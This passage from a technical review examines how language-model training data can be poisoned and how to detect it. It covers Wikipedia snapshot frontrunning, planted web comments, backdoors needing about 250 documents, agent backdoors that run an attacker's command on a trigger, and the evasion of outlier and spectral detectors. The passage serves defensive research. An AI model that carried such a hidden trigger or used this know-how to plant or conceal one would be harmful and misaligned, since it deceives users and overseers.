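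A perceptual hash, which gives similar results for pictures that look alike, would keep more of these images but offer little protection, because an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its hash matches the original's. Developers can also compute their own hashes when they download the images, but this protects the images only from that point on.

Before the study, two of the ten datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, came with SHA-256 or similar hashes of their images, but only one of the six most popular download programs for each dataset checked them. Six other datasets, including CC-3M and LAION-400M, have since published SHA-256 hashes. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, which made about three-quarters of the requests they logged.

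However, both the hashes and the check are optional. LAION-400M's maintainers kept them optional because many users would rather have the extra data. Three more large datasets appeared without image hashes after the paper's first release. The cleaned Re-LAION-5B is still a set of links, according to LAION (2024), so its users face the same choice.

### Edits timed for a snapshot

Wikipedia avoids the problem of changing links by publishing complete copies of its text twice a month. But each copy preserves any vandalism on a page at the moment of copying, even if an editor removes it minutes later. An attacker can exploit this by editing an article just before Wikipedia copies it, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning. Wikipedia copied its articles in a predictable order, and the researchers could usually estimate to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article.

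The researchers studied 18 months of edit history, without making any edits themselves, and found that about 32% of reversions took more than an hour. Combining this with the uncertainty in their timing, they estimated that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits to the English Wikipedia would end up in the snapshot. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

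One attacker could realistically poison less than 6.5% of Wikipedia. To reach that share, they would have to edit every article once, and Wikipedia would block them long before they finished. An attacker interested in only one article could raise their chance of poisoning it above 6.5% by trying repeatedly.

Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over a longer period. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so the researchers estimate that spreading a snapshot over 24 hours would protect about 89.5% of articles from a randomly timed edit. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Editors would catch 90% of malicious edits in a day, compared with 50% in five minutes. Neither measure helps against an edit that looks correct to the editors.

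Common Crawl is harder to protect because nobody approves its pages and outsiders can sometimes add text to a page through its comments. One suggestion is to trust an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites. A developer would have to count the sites before removing duplicates, and an attacker could still pass the check by setting up many sites.

Carlini and colleagues also propose a public log of dataset versions, like the logs that record websites' security certificates. A maintainer could add the root of each new version to this log, where nobody can secretly change old entries. Two developers could then confirm that they had received the same dataset, even if an intruder had taken over the maintainer's server.

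### The 2025 joint guidance

The US National Security Agency wrote NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in defence, government and critical infrastructure. The guidance covers three areas of risk:

- **The data supply chain**, where data may be bad on arrival or change afterwards.
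- **Maliciously modified data**, which includes poisoning. This part also covers accidental problems such as duplicates and missing documentation.
- **Data drift**, where the inputs a model receives in use come to differ from its training data, for example because another system has switched from miles to kilometres.

The table lists its ten recommendations, with an assessment of how practical each would be for a pretraining set of billions of web pages.

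| Recommendation | Practical at web scale? |
|---|---|
| Use reliable sources and track provenance | Partly. A developer can record which crawl supplied a page, but can't vouch for millions of authors. |
| Use hashes to check data in storage and in transit | Yes, from the moment of download. |
| Sign the original data and every revision | Yes, if the developer signs one root for each version. |
| Use trusted computing infrastructure, including secure enclaves (isolated areas for processing) | Partly. Strict access rules are practical, but processing everything in enclaves would be expensive. |
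| Classify data by sensitivity and control access | Yes for whole sources, but hardly page by page. |
| Encrypt data | Yes, but this has little value for public pages and doesn't remove poison. |
| Store data on certified devices | Yes, at extra cost. |
| Use privacy-preserving techniques | Partly. Programs can mask many personal details, but the guidance warns that some techniques need too much computing. |
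| Erase drives securely before reuse or disposal | Yes. |
| Keep reassessing the risks | Yes. |

Most of the practical measures protect data after the developer has received them. NSA and its partners admit that web crawls have no trusted curator and no original version to hash, and they call filtering at this scale a "best-effort endeavor". They advise organisations without the resources for proper checks not to use web-crawled data until better safeguards exist. Few small developers are likely to follow that advice, since they have little else to pretrain on.

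Two of the more useful instructions are to check the database's certificate at the start of every training run, stopping if the check fails, and to store an edited item as a new entry while keeping the old one. Asking suppliers to certify that their data contain no *known* compromised material is weaker, because a supplier that has never looked could sign honestly.

In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, clean examples made the poison far more effective, so the guidance's suggestion to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples with clean data needs qualifying. So does its suggestion that sudden changes in a model's performance are more likely to mean an attack and gradual ones drift, because a backdoor may cause neither until its trigger appears.

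### Four kinds of record

Developers can choose among several formats for recording provenance. They differ in how much of the record a program can read, but all of them require someone to supply the facts.

A datasheet documents a dataset for human readers. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al.) proposed a standard list of questions about why the creators made a dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what people should use it for, and who maintains it. The creators answer in free text, so they can explain difficult choices, such as why a hospital excluded certain patients. But a program can't easily compare a thousand datasheets, and only the reader checks the answers.

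Croissant is a machine-readable format for describing datasets, maintained by the industry consortium MLCommons. It leaves the data files unchanged and adds the description as a separate layer (*Croissant*, 2024). Version 1.1 requires a name, description, licence, creator and publication date, among other fields (MLCommons, *Croissant Format Specification*, 2026). It can also record which earlier dataset a file came from, what program processed it, or which annotator chose an individual label.

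These provenance fields and the SHA-256 hashes for each file are optional. MLCommons strongly recommends including the hashes for datasets with fixed versions, but advises omitting them for files that their owners keep updating. If a file is a list of image links, its hash covers only the list, not the linked images.

The Open Data Institute counts more than 800,000 datasets with Croissant descriptions on the hosting site Hugging Face alone, and Common Crawl has adopted version 1.1, according to MLCommons (2026). But a hosting site can generate a description automatically from existing documentation, and would copy any errors in it, such as the wrong licences that the Data Provenance Initiative found. Google Research's *Croissant* describes a free program that validates the files, but the program can't check whether the named creator made the data. Even the specification's opening example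 has a mistake of this kind. Its "sha256" values are 32 characters long instead of 64, so no file could match them.

The Data & Trust Alliance, a business consortium, wrote its Data Provenance Standards for companies that exchange data. In March 2025 it announced that the standards body OASIS would develop them further, with support from Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat, according to OASIS (2025). The scope of OASIS's new committee includes data as small as single tables and columns in a database, according to the *Call for Participation*.

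OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) describes a common way to record data's origin, movement, integrity and quality so that software can check them. The OASIS committee finished a draft in May 2026 and invited public comments until 12 June. With a shared format, buyers would not have to read a different form from every supplier, but they would still have to decide whether to believe what each supplier recorded.

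A software bill of materials, or SBOM, lists the components of a program so that its users can find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary guidance on what an AI version should contain at a minimum. This includes each dataset's name, identifier, hash, provenance, sensitivity and licence, and the software its creators used to make it. If developers had kept SBOMs like this in 2023, they could have quickly found every model trained on LAION-5B when LAION withdrew it.

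A bill's author signs it, which shows who issued it and that nobody has changed it since. But the author may not be the organisation that made the dataset, and may know only what that organisation disclosed. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says a bill isn't enough to secure a supply chain unless it is connected to other security tools, such as vulnerability scanners.

| Record | What it adds | Who verifies it |
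|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Explanations of how and why people made the dataset | Readers, if they investigate |
| Croissant | A machine-readable description, with optional hashes and history | Programs can check its form and any hashes; people must check the facts |
| OASIS draft | A common form for data that companies exchange | Software can check the entries; buyers must check the facts |
| Bill of materials for AI | A list of the datasets behind a model or system | Anyone can check the signature; users must check the facts |

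### Connecting the records to the hashes

Every legitimate processing step changes the data and therefore the hashes. When a developer extracts the gardener's advice from a web page, the hash of the page can't be used to verify the extracted text. A provenance record can link the two versions if it gives the root of the data before the step, the exact program and settings used, and the root afterwards.

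An auditor can then run the same program on the same input and check whether the new root matches. If it does, nobody slipped extra text into the output. This check only works if the program gives the same result each time, and some programs don't. A step that samples pages at random needs a record of its starting number. A quality classifier may give slightly different scores on different chips, so a page near the cut-off could be kept in one run and dropped in another. Saving the classifier's scores and hashing them along with the data solves this.

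Repeating every step on trillions of words would be very expensive. Text extraction handles each page separately, so an auditor can rerun it on a random sample of files and check each result against the tree. This would reveal a program that had altered many pages, but would probably miss one that had altered only a few hundred.

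## How training data are poisoned and how much poison is needed

Missing a few hundred altered pages in an audit matters only if that many can do harm. To judge the risk, a developer needs to know how much text an attacker could get into the training data and how much would be enough to change the model. Researchers have measured both, but usually in separate experiments with different kinds of poison, so their figures are harder to combine than they seem.

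### Comments on ordinary web pages

Buying lapsed domains or timing edits to Wikipedia gives an attacker access to only a few known sources. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection used to train Olmo 3, while Common Crawl makes up 97%. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an attacker could add text to the pages in Common Crawl through their comment sections, much as propagandists use networks of automated accounts to reach human readers.

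The researchers posted nothing on live websites. They took stored copies of pages from a late-2025 crawl, replaced real comments with their own text, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through the extraction and filtering steps used for Dolma 3. They then multiplied three probabilities:

P(included) = P(accepts comments) × P(survives extraction) × P(survives filtering)

Each probability applies only to pages that passed the step before.

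| Step | Share that passes | Details |
|---|---|---|
| The page accepts comments | 3.4% | A program searched 181,857 pages for signs of a comment system. |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | The extraction program discards some comments along with menus and other clutter. |
| The page survives filtering | 5.5% | Rules on length, symbols and repetition pass 28.8% of pages. The English filter passes 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier 47.1% of what remains. |

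The product is about 0.13%, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. Removing duplicate documents made no difference. In another test, a language model revised the planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but their survival rate did not rise significantly. The filters work on whole pages, so a short comment has little influence on the result.

### How to read the 0.13%

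If an attacker posted on every Common Crawl page that takes comments, poisoned pages would make up 0.13% of the documents, about twice Wikipedia's share. Few attackers would need that many. To get 250 poisoned pages into the training data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013). Only 3.4% of those would have a comment section, so the attacker would post a little over 6,000 comments, a modest spam campaign.

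The true probability could well be lower. In a separate sample, only 23% of the pages with comment systems accepted posts from people without an account. If an attacker used only those pages, and they survived processing at the same rate, the probability would fall to about 0.03%. Some sites also have spam protection that doesn't show up in a stored copy of the page. The estimate also doesn't account for timing, since the crawler has to visit after the attacker posts the comment and before a moderator deletes it.

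The probability could be higher for some developers. The English filter removes about 60% of the pages that reach it, so a developer who keeps other languages would let more poisoned pages through. Graf and colleagues also warn that in a language with little text online, the same number of comments would make up a larger share of the data.

The 0.13% is a share of documents, and the poison's share of the text would be much smaller. If the average page had 750 words, a comment of 37.5 words would be 5% of the page, and the poison would make up less than 0.007% of the words in the dataset.

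WordPress, a program for running websites, was present on 85% of the pages with comments, so stricter default settings in WordPress would block much of this route. Site owners can require accounts and limit how fast anyone posts. Developers can remove comments during text extraction or filter them separately, though removing them all would also discard useful discussion.

### Why advertisements failed as a route

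Graf and colleagues found that advertising doesn't work as a way to put text on other people's websites, because of how web pages load advertisements. It would otherwise probably be an easier method, since anyone can buy space through an advertising network.

Common Crawl stores a page as the server first sends it, before any scripts run. Advertising slots are usually empty at that point because a script in the reader's browser fills them later. Among more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 stored pages, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none held a text advertisement.

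Some crawlers do run the scripts, so the researchers reloaded 10,000 of the pages in a full browser. About 76% of the slots now contained an advertisement in a frame, which is a separate page displayed inside the main one. Browsers keep a frame's contents apart from the main page for security, so the extracted text did not include these advertisements. Another 5.6% of slots had text in the main page, but it was either automatic topic suggestions from Google or stray code, none of it written by advertisers.

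### Effects on models of five sizes

Graf and colleagues tested whether planted comments would change a model. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text from Dolma 3 mixed with comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They gave each model new questions about the same companies and compared the probabilities of two answers that were identical except for swapped company names. Models trained on clean data gave the answer for the favoured company the higher probability 51% to 57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to this rate, for two proportions of poison in the pretraining text.

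| Parameters | Before fine-tuning, 0.001% poison | Before fine-tuning, 0.1% poison | After fine-tuning, 0.001% poison | After fine-tuning, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

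Before fine-tuning, a small amount of poison caused a large shift, and in the largest model, a hundred times as much poison less than doubled it. Fine-tuning on clean data removed most of the shift. At the higher poison rate, about 40% of it remained in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest. The remaining two or three points could be due to chance, because there were only 20 test questions for each pair of companies.

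The comments in that test looked like chat transcripts, which a filter could easily spot. Plain prose without labels had nearly the same effect before fine-tuning, but almost none of that effect remained afterwards in the two largest models.

In these experiments, the researchers assumed that the poison had already got in, and mixed the comments directly into the training text instead of leaving them inside web pages. The lower rate is more realistic, because 0.1% of all text is far more than comments could plausibly supply.

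Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on four kinds of poison. Random characters survived in only 1.2% of documents and a planted trigger string in 6.7%, but claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting removes most artificial-looking poison but keeps most false statements, because a good paraphrase preserves meaning.

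### Fine-tuning datasets and downloaded models

Attackers can poison fine-tuning data without getting past a web crawler. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) consider these attacks more powerful than pre-training attacks but less practical, because companies often check their fine-tuning data by hand. This is less reassuring for developers who download a public dataset or buy answers from contractors they have never met.

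Backdoors are a particular concern for developers of coding agents, which are models that take actions such as editing files and running commands, because a backdoor in an agent can do more than produce bad text. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft account of supply-chain attacks after pretraining, that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can trigger remote code execution, in which an attacker's program runs on someone else's computer. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model, which another developer can download and train further. A developer who starts from a poisoned checkpoint could inspect all of their own training examples and find nothing wrong.

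### Why 250 documents were enough

Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of the training data. For a model like Olmo 3, with six trillion tokens of pretraining text, 0.1% would be six billion tokens, more than most attackers could insert. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly and colleagues, tested whether the amount an attacker needs grows with the dataset.

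The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They gave each model about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for efficient training, and also tried half and double that amount for the two smaller sizes. Each dataset included 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained each combination from three random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

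Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so gibberish scores high. An increase of 50 means the output is noticeably garbled. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 were too few. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The same number of documents therefore worked even when their share of the data was more than 20 times smaller.

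If the amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of documents, an attacker would need far more than 250 web comments. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, while a comment of 37.5 words has about 50. Graf and colleagues arrive at 250 comments by combining the number of poisoned documents with the estimate for web comments, which doesn't account for this difference in length.

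### When the count matters more than the rate

A backdoor affects inputs that clean text almost never includes, so extra clean text gives the model little reason to unlearn it. A simplified model shows how far this goes. Suppose each poisoned document strengthens the backdoor by *a*, and each training step weakens it by a small fraction *d*. If *N* poisoned documents are spread evenly over *T* steps, the final strength is:

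S = aN × (1 − e^(−dT)) / (dT)

When *dT* is small, the last factor is close to 1 and *S* is about *aN*, so only the number of poisoned documents matters. When *dT* is large, *S* is about (*a*/*d*) × (*N*/*T*), so only their rate matters.

With 250 documents, *a* equal to 1 and *d* equal to 0.00000001, lengthening training from 100,000 steps to 2 million only reduces the strength from 250 to 248. If *d* is 0.00001, the strength falls from 158 to 12.5. The results for the gibberish backdoor look like the first case. Larger models may also learn more from each example, which would raise *a* and help offset any dilution.

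Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor, though. In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison from 0.1% to 5% of the data, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. When they then trained the model on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, the backdoor slowly weakened. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they made only three such comparisons, so they drew no general rule.

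The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's chatbot model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on the backdoor's success. They found the same pattern in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through the company's public service. In both stages, the models behaved normally without the trigger.

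The claim that a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough to backdoor even the largest models is still an extrapolation. The biggest dataset in these experiments had 260 billion tokens, less than a twentieth of Olmo 3's six trillion. The pretraining experiments also covered only two simple behaviours, and nobody fine-tuned those models afterwards to see whether the backdoors would survive in a finished chatbot.

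### What survives fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues had tested survival a year earlier. They trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison, and then turned them into chatbots with clean supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They tried to plant four behaviours:

- **Gibberish after a trigger** survived almost perfectly, affecting up to 100% of responses.
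- **Repeating the prompt after a trigger**, which could expose private instructions, also survived. In models with more than a billion parameters, it revealed more of the prompt than a carefully worded request to a clean model did.
- **False or biased comparisons**, such as calling California larger than Texas, survived without any trigger, so they could affect every user who asked.
- **Obeying harmful requests after a trigger** did not measurably survive. The trigger still changed the 7-billion-parameter model's replies, but they were often incoherent instead of harmful.

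The last result differs from earlier work on "sleeper agents", in which backdoors survived safety training. Those backdoors came from fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, whereas here the poison was present only in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn such a complicated response.

They then reduced the poison for the gibberish backdoor, which still clearly survived at 0.001% of the data but not at 0.0001%. All the models had trained on 100 billion tokens, so changing the rate also changed the count, and the result can't distinguish a minimum rate from a minimum count. The two rates correspond to about 1 million and 100,000 poisoned tokens. The 420,000 tokens that worked for Souly and colleagues lie between these counts, so the two sets of experiments agree better than they appear to from their headline figures.

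Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could poison 0.1% of a model's training data. They multiplied the share of Wikipedia that well-timed edits could poison (6.5%) by Wikipedia's share of an earlier Olmo dataset (4.3%), which gave about 0.27%. The same calculation gives only about 0.004% for the newer Dolma 3, where Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of documents.

The results for biased comparisons are harder to reconcile. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the bias survived fine-tuning in Zhang and colleagues' tests at up to 7 billion parameters, but mostly disappeared in Graf and colleagues' tests at 1.3 billion. The two groups used different fine-tuning data, and only Zhang and colleagues added DPO. Neither group varied the fine-tuning enough to show which difference mattered. Developers therefore can't count on ordinary fine-tuning to remove a planted opinion.

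### Backdoors that make an agent act

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a backdoor that was meant to make an AI agent download and run an attacker's program, a more dangerous behaviour than producing gibberish. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, with poison in up to 0.1% of the data. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. This involved supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and a program rewards correct results.

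They compared two triggers: a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, and a kind of ordinary file path that could appear in a user's own request. The table shows the share of about 1,000 test prompts on which the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. These results are for the more effective of two kinds of poison, measured after all the clean training.

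| Parameters | Rare string | Ordinary file path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

Without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and their scores on ordinary tests were about the same as those of clean models. After pretraining, for example, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean ones 58.3%.

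But 0.1% of the data amounted to about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut this to 2,500, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% in a matching run at the full rate. This backdoor was therefore weak even with ten times the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish. A 1.4% success rate could still be useful to an attacker who can target many users. The researchers ran only one training run at each lower poisoning rate, and they did not test these rates with the file-path trigger, which was by far the stronger one.

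The table below compares the pretraining results. Some rows give only the poisoning rates that researchers tested, so the minimum needed could be lower.

| Planted behaviour | Poison tested | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 250 documents worked at every model size (Souly and colleagues) | Survived at about 1 million poisoned tokens (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Repeating the prompt after a trigger | 0.1% | Survived (Zhang and colleagues) |
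| Favouring one company | 0.001% had an effect before fine-tuning (Graf and colleagues) | Mostly gone in larger models (Graf and colleagues), but survived at 0.1% (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Obeying harmful requests after a trigger | 0.1% | No measurable effect (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Running an attacker's command after a trigger | 0.1%, and 2,500 documents | Strong at 0.1% with an ordinary trigger; faint at 2,500 documents with a rare one (Hu and colleagues) |

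The experiments also gave different results on whether larger models are more vulnerable. The agent backdoors grew stronger with model size, while the company preferences faded more in larger models. This may be because clean fine-tuning rarely includes a backdoor's trigger, so it leaves the backdoor intact, but it does change how a model answers ordinary questions, including those about companies. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at keeping a rare association through later training. All these models are tiny compared with commercial ones, so we can't yet infer much from either trend about a model a hundred times larger.

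### A theory of general damage

Poison can also make a model slightly worse at everything, and for that kind of harm the rate matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compare a poisoned model's perplexity on clean text with that of a matching clean model:

Δ = P(poisoned) / P(clean) − 1

When they trained language models similar to Olmo on randomly corrupted data, the damage roughly followed a power law in the poison rate ε:

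Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

The exponent *a* was not a whole number, which is unexpected because the damage should grow with ε². Training on clean data should bring a model close to the minimum of its loss, and a small share of poison moves it away from that point by a distance proportional to ε. Near the minimum, the loss curve is shaped like the bottom of a bowl, so the loss rises with the square of the distance. Halder and colleagues prove that growth with ε² is the normal result whenever the training objective depends smoothly on the poison rate.

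They get a fractional exponent by assuming that much of the useful information comes from rare, extreme examples, and that training in effect limits the influence of anything beyond a cut-off τ. A low cut-off loses information, which causes an error of about τ^(−β). A high cut-off lets the poison pull harder, which causes an error of about ετ^γ. Here β and γ describe how quickly each error changes with the cut-off. The two errors balance when:

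τ = ε^(−1/(β + γ))

Each error is then about ε^(β/(β + γ)). The damage grows with its square, so:

a = 2β / (β + γ)

If β and γ are equal, *a* is 1, so halving the poison halves the damage. Under the ε² rule, halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter.

Halder and colleagues also solved a simplified model exactly and found that the exponent depends on how much data there is relative to the size of the problem. With one plausible setting for how common extreme examples are, the exponent is 0.6 when data is limited and 1.33 when data is ample. Removing 99% of the poison would then cut the damage about 16-fold in the first case and 460-fold in the second. In their language models, the exponent also changed during training and rose with model size, so a developer can't assume that the damage curve measured in one small run holds for a large one. They present the link between their simplified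 model and real language models only as a hypothesis.

The theory and the finding that a fixed count is enough describe different harms, so they need not conflict. Δ is an average over ordinary text, which almost never contains a backdoor's trigger. At a poison rate of 0.00016%, the general damage could easily be too small to notice while the trigger works every time. The language-model experiments behind the theory also used higher poison rates than backdoor research does, because the effect on average performance would otherwise have been hard to see.

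### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data can help an attacker, as the bird-name and number-list experiments showed. Neither the count nor the rate of poison explains this, because adding clean data leaves the count unchanged and lowers the rate. Clarke and colleagues also varied the share of poison while keeping the size of the fine-tuning set fixed. The backdoor was strongest at intermediate shares and nearly absent when the data was all clean or all poisoned. So replacing clean examples with poisoned ones could weaken the backdoor, even though it raised both the count and the rate of poison.

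The researchers use a simple regression to model the contrast that clean examples provide. A version with two factors looks like this:

trait = w₁ × task + w₂ × trigger

Here *task* is 1 if the prompt involves the task in the fine-tuning data, such as continuing a list of numbers, and *trigger* is 1 if the prompt mentions Michael. In the poisoned examples both are 1 and the trait is present, so training only requires w₁ and w₂ to add up to 1. If the model can learn the link with the task more easily, w₁ ends up close to 1 and w₂ close to 0. In the clean examples, *task* is 1 but *trigger* is 0 and the trait is absent. Adding them pushes w₁ towards 0, so w₂ has to rise towards 1. When someone later mentions Michael in a question about something else, *task* is 0 and the result depends only on w₂, so the trait appears.

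The experiments fit this explanation. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the poisoned ones in task and format. Unrelated instructions weakened it without removing it. The effect disappeared when the researchers took the trigger out of the poisoned number lists.

This also helps explain why Souly and colleagues saw so little effect from extra clean data in their own fine-tuning. For every poisoned request with the trigger, their datasets contained one harmful request without it, followed by a refusal. The necessary contrast was therefore there from the start, and the data they added was of a different kind. Diluting a suspect fine-tuning set with unrelated text may weaken a backdoor a little, but adding good examples of the same task could strengthen it.

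## Screening a dataset for poisoned examples

Adding good examples to a dataset can make poisoning more effective, so a developer who suspects that a dataset is poisoned has to find the poisoned examples and remove them. Web datasets are too large for anyone to read in full, and a random sample will nearly always miss a few hundred poisoned documents among millions. Developers therefore use detectors, programs that score how suspicious each example is and flag those above a threshold.

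Recall is the share of poisoned examples that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises both. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, and it depends on both the detector and how much of the dataset is poisoned.

| Detector | What it measures | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Text rules | Listed words, odd characters, unusually frequent phrases | A list of what to look for, or clean text for comparison |
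| Perplexity filter | How unpredictable a text is | A language model |
| Outlier detection on embeddings | How far an example is from the others | A model that computes embeddings, and mostly clean data |
| Spectral signatures | How far an example lies along the data's main direction of variation | Labels, a model trained on the suspect data, and a limit on how much poison to expect |
| Activation clustering | Whether the examples with one label form two groups | Labels, and a model trained on the suspect data |
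| Influence estimates | How training on an example would change a model | A model, and samples of the unwanted behaviour |
| Language model as judge | What an example says | A capable model and written instructions |

### Text rules and perplexity filters

The simplest rules search for listed strings or strange characters, so they find only what someone thought to list. Comparing word frequencies with those of a clean dataset is more flexible. If a word appears 300 times in the suspect data and twice in a clean dataset of the same size, the 150-fold difference is a reason to look at the examples containing it. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that this check and a language-model judge both stopped standard poisoning attacks in tests.

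The filters that developers already run on web pages are a poor way to screen for poisoned examples, because they are meant to remove junk. Graf and colleagues found that 5.5% of pages passed the filters when planted comments replaced the real ones, compared with 7.2% with the original comments, a difference they did not consider significant.

A perplexity filter flags the texts that a language model predicts least well. It should catch documents full of gibberish, like those in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. But it will also flag price lists, chemical formulas and old poetry, and it will miss false claims that are written fluently.

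A method called ONION applies the same idea to single words. It removes a word if the text becomes much more predictable without it. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ONION on four question-answering datasets. A backdoor triggered by a rare word still worked more than 90% of the time on three of them. One triggered by a writing style worked more than 92% of the time on all four, presumably because no single word was out of place. ONION also reduced the model's accuracy, from 39% to 26% on one dataset.

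### Outliers among embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. To look for outliers, a developer computes an embedding for every example, measures how far each is from the others, and flags the most distant ones. This doesn't require labels, but a rule that flags the most distant 2% will also flag 2% of a clean dataset, and these are likely to include its only examples of a dialect or a rare disease.

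Researchers have known for years that attackers can get around such methods. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, studied five of them on simple classifiers that sort texts into two classes:

| Defence | What it removes |
|---|---|
| Centroid distance | Examples far from the average of their class |
| Slab | Examples far from that average along the line between the two class averages |
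| Loss | Examples that a model trained on all the data fits badly |
| Singular value decomposition (SVD) | Examples that lie largely outside the data's few main directions |
| Nearest neighbours | Examples far from their fifth-nearest neighbour |

"Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses" reports tests of defences that remove anomalous examples before training. The older attacks tested all failed. New attacks designed to get past the defences, limited to 3% poisoned data, raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film review classifier's from 12% to 29%.

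Two weaknesses explain the result. A nearest-neighbour detector treats an example with close neighbours as normal, even if all those neighbours are poisoned. A centroid detector accepts any example within its distance limit, so an attacker can search for the most harmful examples within that limit. Koh and colleagues gave their attackers unusual advantages, including knowledge of the clean data, the test set and the defender's training method. They also studied general damage to small linear models, not backdoors in language models. Still, these experiments are a good reason to distrust any detector tested only against attackers who didn't know about it.

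### Spectral signatures

Poisoned examples that look ordinary on the page may stand out inside a model that has trained on them. A classifier with a backdoor has learned to react strongly to the trigger, and Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use that reaction to find the examples responsible:

1. Train a model on the whole suspect dataset.
2. Take all the examples with one label. For each, record the model's representation, which is the list of numbers that one of its later layers produces.
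3. Centre the representations by subtracting their average, R̄, from each.
4. Find the direction *v* in which the centred representations vary most.
5. Score each example by its squared projection onto that direction: τᵢ = ((Rᵢ − R̄) · v)².
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores. The number to remove is 1.5 times the most poisoned examples the developer expects.
7. Repeat for every label, then train a new model on what is left.

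To see why this works, suppose that 95 clean examples have an average position of 0 in some direction and a variance of 1, and that five poisoned examples are at 12. The average of all 100 is 0.6. A poisoned example then scores (12 − 0.6)², or about 130, while a clean one at −2 scores only 6.8. If a share ε of the examples is poisoned and lies a distance Δ from the rest, the poison adds this much variance:

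ε(1 − ε)Δ² = 0.05 × 0.95 × 144 ≈ 6.8

If the clean examples have a variance of about 1 in every other direction, the direction of the poison easily has the largest variance. If only 0.00025% of the documents were poisoned, or 250 in 100 million, the same distance would add only 0.00036 to the variance. Some ordinary difference between texts, such as length or subject, would then have the largest variance.

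Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 in each of ten classes. Adding 250 poisoned images was enough to make a model misclassify about 90% of images with the trigger. The method often removed every poisoned image. After retraining, the error rate on images with the trigger was within one percentage point of a clean model's. The same calculation did not work on the raw pixels, so the first round of training is essential.

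A year later, *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reported much worse detection of a different kind of poison. The researchers gave the detector the poisoned class, which had 100 poisoned images among 800, and set it to flag 135 images. For most pairs of classes they tested, it found none of the poisoned images, and at best it found almost half. The poisoned images had nearly the same representations as the clean ones.

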